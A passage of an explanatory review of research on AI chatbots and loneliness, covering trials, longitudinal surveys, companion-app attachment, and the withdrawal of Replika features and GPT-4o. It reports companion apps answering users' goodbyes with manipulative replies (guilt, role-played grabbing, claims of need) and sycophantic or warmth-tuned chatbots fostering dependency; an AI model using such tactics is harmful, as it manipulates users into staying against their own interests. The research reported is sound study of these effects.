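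A chatbot can make people feel very well heard yet do little for their loneliness, partly because people care who is listening. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI. De Freitas's results are consistent with this, since the people who thought the chatbot was human had the largest drop in loneliness. However, that group contained only 32 people, and they had started out lonelier than those who knew it was a chatbot.

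People also say they want comfort from humans. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from AI or from someone close to them. They rated emotional support as much more important when it came from a person (d = 0.77), and the same was true of validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). They had no clear preference between the two for practical advice and new perspectives.

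When another 391 people discussed their situations with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, those with the sycophantic one reported receiving more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more validation (d = 0.73), but no more information. The sycophantic chatbot therefore gave people more of the kinds of support that they say they would rather get from a friend.

The psychologist Nicholas Epley doubts that this support can produce real connection. He told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. Being known does seem to differ from being heard. A stranger on a train can hear someone out, but a friend will still remember the conversation a month later and may change their plans because of it.

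Li suggests another explanation, that people also need to give support. Her team's analysis of the messages found that students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, although Sam expressed more empathy towards them than the fellow student did. This fits Smith and colleagues' point that a partner without needs gives people little chance to help. Li's explanation remains a hypothesis, because her team did not vary how much support the students could give. A fellow student also differs from Sam in many other ways, such as being someone they might meet in person.

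### Chatbots built to treat a problem

Someone who believes that a break-up proves nobody will ever love them needs comfort, but also needs that belief questioned. General-purpose chatbots are a poor fit because they tend to agree with users. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested a chatbot called overit that tries to both comfort users and question such beliefs in a single conversation of about 20 minutes.

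The conversation has four stages. First, overit asks what happened and looks for harsh conclusions, such as "I'm not good enough". It then picks at least one of these beliefs and goes through the evidence for and against it. Third, it asks "what if" questions that suggest other explanations. Finally, it helps the user put into words what has changed.

Sycophancy makes this hard to build, because a model told both to comfort and to challenge users tends only to comfort them. Menzel and colleagues therefore make two requests each turn. The first gets a reply from Claude Sonnet 4.5 using only the instructions for the current stage. The second checks the recent conversation for signs of progress, such as whether the user has seriously considered another explanation. The program can't move past the second stage until this check has found a core belief to work on.

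The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults to a session with overit or to questionnaires alone. Among those who answered again after a week, scores on a break-up distress scale had fallen by 9.2 points in the overit group and 3.7 in the questionnaire-only group (d = 0.70). After about a month, the drops were 9.8 and 7.3 points (d = 0.26). The questionnaire-only group had largely caught up, so overit seems mainly to have sped up a recovery that was already under way.

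A medium-to-large effect after one conversation is impressive, but a third of participants had dropped out by the end of the first week. The comparison group talked to nobody, so some of the benefit may have come from 20 minutes of attention or from expecting to feel better. Participants had broken up almost 18 months earlier on average, and nearly a third were already in a new relationship, so someone whose partner has just left might respond differently.

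Other trials of purpose-built chatbots have had encouraging results, but against weak comparison groups. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion had better wellbeing, less loneliness and a stronger sense of connection to their university than students without the app. In the best-known clinical trial, published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had developed, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Over four weeks, its users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list.

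These three trials measured different outcomes, so they don't show that clinical chatbots work and general ones don't. The Overit trial measured distress about one event, the Therabot trial measured symptoms, and the Sam trial measured students' loneliness, which may depend on having people around. None of them compared a purpose-built chatbot with a general-purpose one, so it is still unclear how much more the special design helps than 20 minutes with ordinary ChatGPT.

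## What happens over months of use?

People who feel isolated tend to use chatbots more for company a few months later. In one year-long study, people who had used chatbots more for company also went on to feel more isolated. Nobody has yet shown that the chatbots caused this, and the evidence that they do so by reducing the time people spend with others is even weaker.

### Relief, displacement or selection?

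Suppose Ruth talks to her chatbot most nights for a year. She could end up less lonely, because it keeps her company when nobody else is awake. Researchers call this social compensation and expect it mainly in people with few friends. She could also end up lonelier because she has stopped ringing her sister, which would be social displacement. Or the chatbot may not affect her loneliness, and she uses it so much because things with Tom are bad, which is the selection problem again.

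These explanations can all be true of the same person. Someone might start using AI because she is lonely, feel better every night and still see her friends less after a few months.

The worry about displacement is older than chatbots. Robert Kraut, who worked on both of the Character.AI studies below, co-wrote a 1998 paper on whether the internet reduced people's social involvement and well-being. Later evidence is fairly reassuring, at least for older people. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* draws on four surveys of 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over, in which more social use of the internet predicted slightly lower loneliness later (β = −0.07). But they were using the internet to reach other people, so the finding may not apply to chatbots.

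Researchers also can't measure AI's effect just by checking whether people talk to each other less than they used to, because that decline began long before ChatGPT. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings from over 2,000 people, in which the number of words spoken per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019.

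A better approach is to survey the same people repeatedly and estimate two equations:

loneliness later = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use later = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

Displacement predicts that b is positive, so heavier users become lonelier than we would expect from their current loneliness. Compensation predicts that b is negative. If chatbots merely attract lonely people, d is positive and b is zero. A positive b doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness, because something else, such as Tom slowly losing interest, could increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

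### A year in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults four times over 12 months to test whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, half were in the UK and the rest were in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

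Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, a broad category that included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship. Between 26% and 30% had done so at least once.

The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

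Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which using chatbots a little more or less is unlikely to change, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. Her explanation is plausible, but a single question is also a cruder measure, and testing two outcomes gives researchers two chances to find an effect. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

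The surveys asked about major life events that might offer another explanation, including moves, new relationships and break-ups. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more, so break-ups probably don't explain the pattern. But a list of events would not include a slowly worsening depression or a friendship that fades over a year.

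Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace meals. It is still unknown whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

### Companionship on Character.AI

The most detailed evidence on companion users comes from Character.AI, where people chat with characters that they or other users have created. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to the paper, 237 participants also donated their chat logs, though *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a summary from Stanford, the researchers' university, gives the number as 244.

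Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and about 80% of the donated sessions involved seeking emotional or social support. The 80% figure may be too high. AI models classified the sessions, 68% of which contained romantic role-play, and may have counted a scene in which one character comforts another as support-seeking even when the user wasn't looking for comfort.

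The researchers measured well-being by asking users to rate six statements from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. People who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a point lower than others who used chatbots just as intensively. (The researchers call this coefficient, −0.48, standardised, but the model's intercept of 4.57 implies that it is in points on the scale.) Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from users' descriptions or from their chat logs.

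Across all users, well-being was about 0.27 points higher for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use, so heavy use in itself did not look bad. But the intensity scale partly measures enthusiasm, because it covers pride in using chatbots and regret if they disappeared as well as time spent.

The paper reports that companionship had a stronger link with low well-being among intensive users. This is because heavier use went with higher well-being only among people with other main purposes, by 0.30 points for each standard deviation of intensity. For companionship users, the figure was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, so heavy users were about as well off as light ones.

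Self-disclosure is more worrying. Among companionship users, people one standard deviation more willing to open up to chatbots had well-being about 0.30 points lower (0.08 − 0.38). But the conversations with the most disclosure were largely about emotional distress (61%), suicidal thoughts (18%) and substance use (17.5%). People with such troubles have more to confide, and lower well-being, whatever the chatbot does for them. This result and the one for intensity also depend on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main purpose, and neither was significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship in other ways.

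The paper doesn't support Stanford's claim that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. People with few close ties were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and they had lower well-being. But the link between companionship use and low well-being was no stronger for them than for anyone else (p = 0.51), and the positive link between intensity of use and well-being was stronger among people with fewer ties.

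Companions may have harmed their users, but because everyone answered only once, the results fit at least as well with the possibility that people who were already struggling were more likely to use companions. Fang and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations for the heaviest users in their four-week trial either. The Stanford researchers fear a vicious circle, in which isolated people turn to companions, see even less of other people and become lonelier. They would have to follow users over time to find out whether this happens.

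### Following users for a year

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a follow-up survey about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

People who kept using chatbots tended to use them more personally over time, and some who came for entertainment apparently grew attached. Of the 331 people still using chatbots after a year, 173 had described the relationship in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did so a year later. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to keep using it. They also later sought more companionship from it (β = 0.32) and were more willing to confide in it (β = 0.28), even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels of both.

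How intensely people used AI at the start had no significant direct link to their well-being a year later (β = −0.03), once the researchers accounted for well-being at the start and intensity of use at the end. The same was true of early companionship use and early self-disclosure. More intense use at the end of the year was associated with lower well-being (β = −0.08), but that link was much weaker than the one between people's earlier and later well-being (β = 0.75).

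The paper's subtitle overstates the result by saying that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower well-being, because the use that mattered and the well-being were measured in the same survey. To test whether this affected the result, Zhang and colleagues simulated use during the year by blending each person's usage scores from the two surveys. The link stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier score. This could happen if unhappy people were using Character.AI more at the time of the second survey, or if chatbots do harm that wears off quickly.

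### How much does displacement explain?

The second survey also asked how much time a day people had spent with others in person during the past week. The displacement hypothesis says that chatbot use reduces this time and that less time with people reduces well-being. The researchers estimated each step and multiplied the results:

| Step | β |
|---|---|
| From intensity of chatbot use to time with people in person | −0.17 |
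| From time with people in person to well-being | 0.14 |
| Whole path: −0.17 × 0.14 | about −0.02 |

So a person whose chatbot use is one standard deviation more intensive would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. Judging by the spread of answers to the six questions, a standard deviation of well-being is about 1.4 points on the 7-point scale, so the difference is about 0.03 points. An average difference of about that size would result if one in five of the heavier users marked one of the six answers one point lower.

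The path through in-person contact is statistically significant, so it is probably not a fluke of sampling. But the numbers don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that lower in-person contact "mainly" explained why engaged users had lower well-being. The total link between intensity and well-being was −0.08, and in-person contact accounts for −0.02 of that, less than a third. The remaining −0.06 was not significant, but it may not be zero. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the path through in-person contact was about the same size, and the remaining link was larger (−0.11) and significant.

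Timing is a more serious problem. The calculation assumes that chatbot use comes first, but the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, and had not asked about time with people a year earlier. Someone whose best friend has moved away might have less company, feel worse and fill the evenings with Character.AI, which would produce the same three correlations.

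The follow-up also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. This makes simple comparisons between the start and the follow-up misleading. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 to 4.41, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned. The researchers adjusted their models for each person's estimated chance of returning, though they acknowledge this can't remove every bias.

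The randomised trial that blocked ChatGPT users from AI for two weeks is better evidence of displacement, though the participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

AI can also bring people together. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. If Ruth rehearses with a chatbot what to say to Tom and then rings him, using the chatbot has led to more human contact.

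### A semester among Chinese students

The clearest sign of a benefit over several months comes from China. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) analysed answers from 1,200 students at four colleges, who completed three surveys about eight weeks apart. The students rated how supported they felt when using AI chat tools such as Doubao and DeepSeek, for instance whether they felt cared for.

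Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third (β = −0.17), after adjusting for their earlier loneliness and depression. Students who reported one standard deviation more AI support scored about 0.9 points lower on a loneliness scale from 8 to 32. The link between AI support in the first survey and loneliness in the second was much weaker and not significant (β = −0.04).

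Feeling supported by AI also predicted more social anxiety eight weeks later, in both intervals (β = 0.16 each time). Socially anxious students in turn became lonelier. Multiplying the two effects, as in the displacement calculation, gives an increase in loneliness of about 0.04 standard deviations. These results could mean that easy conversations with AI leave students less practised with people. But Hu didn't measure how much time students spent with others, so the study can't test displacement directly.

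Feeling supported by AI predicted clearly lower loneliness later among students who started with strong support from family and friends (β = −0.29), but almost no change among those who started with weak support (β = −0.02). AI didn't seem to make the second group lonelier, but these are the students it is supposed to help if it compensates for a lack of human support.

These results need caution despite the large sample. Teachers gave the surveys to whole classes, but the data didn't include which class each student was in. Hu therefore could not account for similarities between classmates, so the results may look more certain than they are. The published depression figures are also hard to reconcile. The average score barely changed between the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), yet the share of students above the screening threshold reportedly rose from 55% to 73%.

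### Are the most attached users the loneliest?

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) used a survey to sort 467 American and British adults who used AI socially into five groups, based on factors such as how close they felt to the AI, how useful they found it and how far they believed it could feel. The most attached users were the least lonely, though they should be among the loneliest if AI companions displaced people on a large scale.

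| Group | Share of users | Feeling of closeness and care (1–7) | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |

Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in how close and cared for people felt through using the AI, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The 34% is high partly because the groups were based in part on how close people felt to the AI. The 4% is more informative, and it means that how attached someone is to a chatbot is a poor guide to how lonely they are.

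The intimate-bonded group contained only about 30 people, and everyone answered only one survey. Attachment may have made them less lonely, or people who already had good relationships may have found it easier to enjoy one with an AI companion. People whose companions made them miserable might also have quit before the survey.

Age and circumstances may matter as well. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed older adults in Guangzhou and found that those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human ties. Hu found the opposite among students. But older adults who were more emotionally dependent on the AI tended to be lonelier. This was again a single survey, so it can't show whether AI helped isolated older people or whether the less lonely among them were more willing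 to try it.

### What would settle it?

Repeated surveys can't easily separate a chatbot's effect from other differences between people. Ruth may be both lonelier and fonder of chatbots than her sister for reasons that go back years. Some statistical models remove such stable differences by comparing each person with their own average, but they can't remove causes that change over time. Hu tried one of these models, but it did not produce a stable solution with three surveys.

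Researchers can also use quasi-experiments, which compare people who did and did not do something, without randomly assigning them to either group. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined quasi-experiments on social media data with users' own accounts. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects depend heavily on context, and that what feels good now may not be good for someone in the long run.

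A year-long randomised trial would come much closer to an answer. Researchers could recruit lonely adults who don't yet use a companion and randomly offer them a companion app, a weekly call from a volunteer, or nothing until the year is over. They would need to measure loneliness and time with other people every month, because if the app displaces human contact, that contact should fall before loneliness rises. They could measure contact without relying on participants' memory by using audio recorders like those in the study of spoken words, if participants would tolerate them.

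Such a trial would need roughly 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. That is 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2 and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. If half of those offered the app never open it, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.02, roughly the size of the displacement path on Character.AI, would take about 40,000 people in each group, but an effect that small would hardly matter to any one person.

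People who have talked to the same AI companion for two years need a separate trial, because findings from new users can't be assumed to apply to them. Researchers would pay a randomly chosen half to cut down for several months and see whether they use the time to meet friends, watch television or do nothing in particular.

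## How do products build attachment, and what happens when they change?

Many people who have grown close to a chatbot first came to it for practical help, not companionship. They mentioned something personal and came back because the reply felt kind. In the best experiment so far, a moderately warm chatbot created more attachment than a cold or a very warm one. Attachment also leaves users exposed to the company's decisions, and some have grieved when it changed or withdrew their chatbot.

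### From a practical question to a relationship

Shi and colleagues compare the process to a friendship at work, where people collaborate first and confide later. One of their examples could describe Ruth. Someone asks AI to draft an apology and, while explaining what happened, admits feeling guilty about a fight with their partner. The reply acknowledges the guilt, so the person says more. If the product stores what they said, they have less to explain in the next conversation. The next time they are upset, they are more likely to turn to the chatbot. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that each choice makes the same choice easier later.

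The best evidence concerns the last step. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people assigned personal topics shifted from human to AI confidants, and so did people who could talk about anything they liked, though to a lesser extent. In the second group, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Nobody had told this group to confide in ChatGPT, so their experience is closer to ordinary use. Shi and colleagues piece the earlier steps together from separate studies and users' accounts, none of which followed people through the whole sequence.

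Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes an attachment that formed slowly. Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, started using AI in 2023 to work out the calories in her dogs' food and to write a little poem. In November 2025, she and Theodore, a customised version of Claude, declared their love for each other. Vera has a husband who works a lot, and her friends and family live in another country. She says she didn't set out to find an AI companion and that "it just kind of happened".

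Some people set out to find an AI partner. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025), in *'My Dataset of Love'*, interviewed 12 people in AI romances and 11 other AI users in China. They drew on Knapp's model of human relationships, in which two people meet, find out whether they are compatible, confide more, start to see themselves as a couple and finally commit in public. AI romances can reach that last stage. An influencer called Lisa introduced DAN, her ChatGPT boyfriend, to her mother, and her posts about him attracted more than 900,000 followers. The compatibility stage is different because users can change an AI partner that doesn't suit them.

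These romances affect people very differently. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in a Chinese-language community and concluded that an AI partner intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. That could explain why the same product comforts one person and makes another miserable. But the claim is hard to test with interviews, because almost any outcome can be traced back to how someone felt at the start. The interviewees were also still in their relationships, so the study missed people who had left unhappily.

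### Which features matter?

Psychologists look for four signs of attachment: people stay close to the other party, feel distress when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and get enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though the evidence for the last is tentative. In one interview study, some Replika users kept the app open while they worked, and others talked to it every night before bed.

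The type of product seems to matter. ChatGPT users in a similar survey ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship, unlike the Replika users who felt closer to Replika than to most people in their lives. But people who want a close relationship are also more likely to choose Replika, so researchers need to vary one feature at a time to measure its effect.

Memory did surprisingly little to build attachment in a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, who randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without that access. It seemed slightly more like a friend, but not more likeable or engaging. Warm chatbots also seemed more personalised than cold ones, even when they remembered nothing. Memory may matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for two years.

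A consistent personality may matter more than memory. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memories. Users often write a chatbot's personality themselves, and it can still affect them. For example, a woman can be moved by a chatbot's devotion even though she instructed it to be devoted to her. Pang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which users help create the authenticity they then experience.

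There is less evidence on voice, apart from the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which it led to longer conversations. None of the experiments described here tested unprompted messages from a companion. Such messages could plausibly strengthen attachment, because they restart a conversation the user might not have thought of having.

Some companies also charge for intimacy. When De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika, basic conversation was free, but users who wanted to make it their "partner" or "spouse" had to subscribe, for $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Lifetime subscribers felt closer to their Replikas than monthly subscribers did. People who already feel close have more reason to buy a lifetime subscription, so this doesn't show that paying creates closeness.

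### Liking it less, wanting it more

The strongest evidence is on warmth, and it comes from a trial by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions. Their question came from addiction research, which distinguishes liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people sometimes want a thing more while enjoying it less.

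The researchers adjusted the model's warmth by multiplying a steering vector by a number, λ, from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. At λ = 1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the user's life. The table compares the averages for the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0).

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold |
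|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |

Over the month, people found the warm versions less appealing and felt less understood by them, but became sadder when conversations ended. This looks like wanting without liking, but most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sorry when something ends.

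Attachment peaked when the test model was moderately relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5). The warmest version was less popular, perhaps because people disliked hearing a program claim experiences it couldn't have had. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time, with the typical 2025 model behaving like their test model at λ = 0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore moving towards the level that created the most attachment.

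Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency forming. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would have shown the same pattern if each person's liking and wanting had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Combining warmth with emotional conversations produced one extra case for every 11 people.

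At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Participants' odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. But the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, so this test, the only one of behaviour, supports an effect of warmth less strongly than the questionnaires do. The results do not settle whether any of this is addiction.

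### When users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the product a chance to persuade them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat data. In some groups of long conversations, more than half included a farewell.

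They then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. No real users took part, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for those five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, gave no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently do without such tactics.

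To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
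| Hints at something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

(The remaining tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% of manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used two tactics.)

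The "up to 14×" in the abstract refers to the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people in the conversation for about 80 seconds longer. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Many were just being polite. For example, one person whom the chatbot had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening.

These tactics don't seem to depend on attachment. In a second experiment, hinting at something more worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. De Freitas has since argued that a companion's displays of need exploit the user's urge to look after it, which should work better on attached users. The absence of guilt in the first experiment counts against this idea, though 15 minutes is very little time for a user to start feeling responsible for a companion.

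It is also unclear how far companies planned these replies. The complaint about leaving too soon was the most common tactic in the apps but nearly the least effective, which suggests nobody had carefully optimised the replies. Some users who create characters on Character.AI may want a possessive one.

Companies that do optimise may prefer the subtler tactics. In a further study, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. The average was 74 out of 100 for the grabbed arm and 70 for the claim of need. The hint, which had kept people longest, averaged 43, close to the 46 for a neutral reply.

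### Replika without erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. The company risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for all users. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

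De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared 12,793 posts in Replika forums from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, partly because people were posting about four times as much overall. The negative share of posts rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. The researchers used software to classify the posts, so the results show distress in what people wrote but can't show how many people became ill.

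On 24 March, Replika's parent company, Luka, let only users who had joined before February restore the old version.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some people became just as attached to GPT-4o, although it was a general-purpose model. OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 for most users on 7 August 2025. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend" (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

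Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from that week that used the hashtag #keep4o. In about 27% of them, users expressed an emotional bond with the model, and in 13% they described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many also objected to losing the choice of model. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the typical ChatGPT user.

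Even after GPT-4o was restored, users who selected it did not always get replies from it. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. Someone attached to GPT-4o could be switched to another model just when they most wanted GPT-4o's company.

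On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Newer models now had settings for warmth, and only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it.

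OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users", but did not mention grief. Wu notes that the company had earlier presented lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an advantage of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. OpenAI wanted to reduce part of what some users valued most about the old model.

Users who moved to a newer model had little assurance of keeping it. OpenAI had said that users' feedback on warmth shaped two models, including GPT-5.1. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

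### Is it grief?

Researchers have tried to separate grief from disappointment, since customers also complain when a company changes a soft drink. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. The users expected to be about as disappointed to lose Replika as their favourite app (both 75 out of 100). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than anything else they were asked about except a pet (75). The survey ran in Replika's official online communities, which probably attract its most devoted users, and people don't always predict their feelings well.

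A later study by the same team, which De Freitas summarises, compared Reddit posts about Replika's change with posts about the switch to GPT-5. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and were more likely to say that their companion's personality was completely gone. For both products, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health in their posts.

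Unlike a death, the loss of a chatbot may seem reversible. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 posts from five Reddit communities and found that many users saw their companion as separate from the company's software. Some tried to rescue their companion by loading old chats and character descriptions into another product. This kept some of them from moving on. One user, who kept restoring a companion from saved conversations and watching her "glitch, and die again", called the cycle an addiction.

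The researchers conclude that people find more closure when they end the relationship themselves. That seems plausible, but one of their own examples is evidence against it. A married man who had role-played as a prince with a female knight uninstalled the app because he realised he was spending more and more time on the role-play, and he wrote that he felt "broken".

### Who controls the relationship?

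Adults who talk to an AI partner usually know what it is, and some have good reasons for wanting one. Vera says her alternatives are talking to herself or the dogs. Rob, another of Tait's interviewees, was looking after two sick relatives when he grew close to his AI girlfriend, Lani. He says he would gladly have gone to lunch with a friend instead, but nobody offered. The psychologist Agnieszka Piotrowska told Tait that insulting people for having AI companions could do them more psychological harm than the companions do. On this view, companies do the most harm when they take a companion away.

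Critics can object to these bonds without claiming that users are deluded. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that such relationships have no natural endpoint and that a company can discontinue the product, though much of its account of the resulting harms is speculative. One of Pang's interviewees feared losing her chatbot partner to "the edicts of the platform". The chatbot assured her that nothing could part them, but it can't keep that promise if the company decides otherwise.

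A third party sets the terms of a relationship with an AI companion and can change them for every user on the same day. Insecurity alone doesn't make these relationships worse than others, since a human partner can also leave or change. Companies also help create the preference they satisfy when they set a chatbot's warmth, so users' choices are less independent of the product than they seem. In Kirk's trial, people randomly assigned to a warm chatbot ended the month wanting more AI companionship than those assigned to a cold one.

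This is a better argument for limiting companies' power than for discouraging users. If Vera's bond with Theodore is worth protecting, she needs notice of changes and some way to keep the character she has built. Even if the bond is harmful, a sudden withdrawal is a bad way to end it. Rob has more control than most users because he wrote the platform Lani runs on, which uses several language models at once. If a company retires one, he can replace it, though he can't be sure Lani will seem the same.

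## Is heavy reliance an addiction?

Talking to a chatbot for hours every night is not in itself an addiction, and no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. But some people lose control of their use and describe trying and failing to stop. Nobody knows how many, because the usual questionnaires measure how much people like chatbots and find them useful along with how compulsively they use them.

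### Six signs and one heavy user

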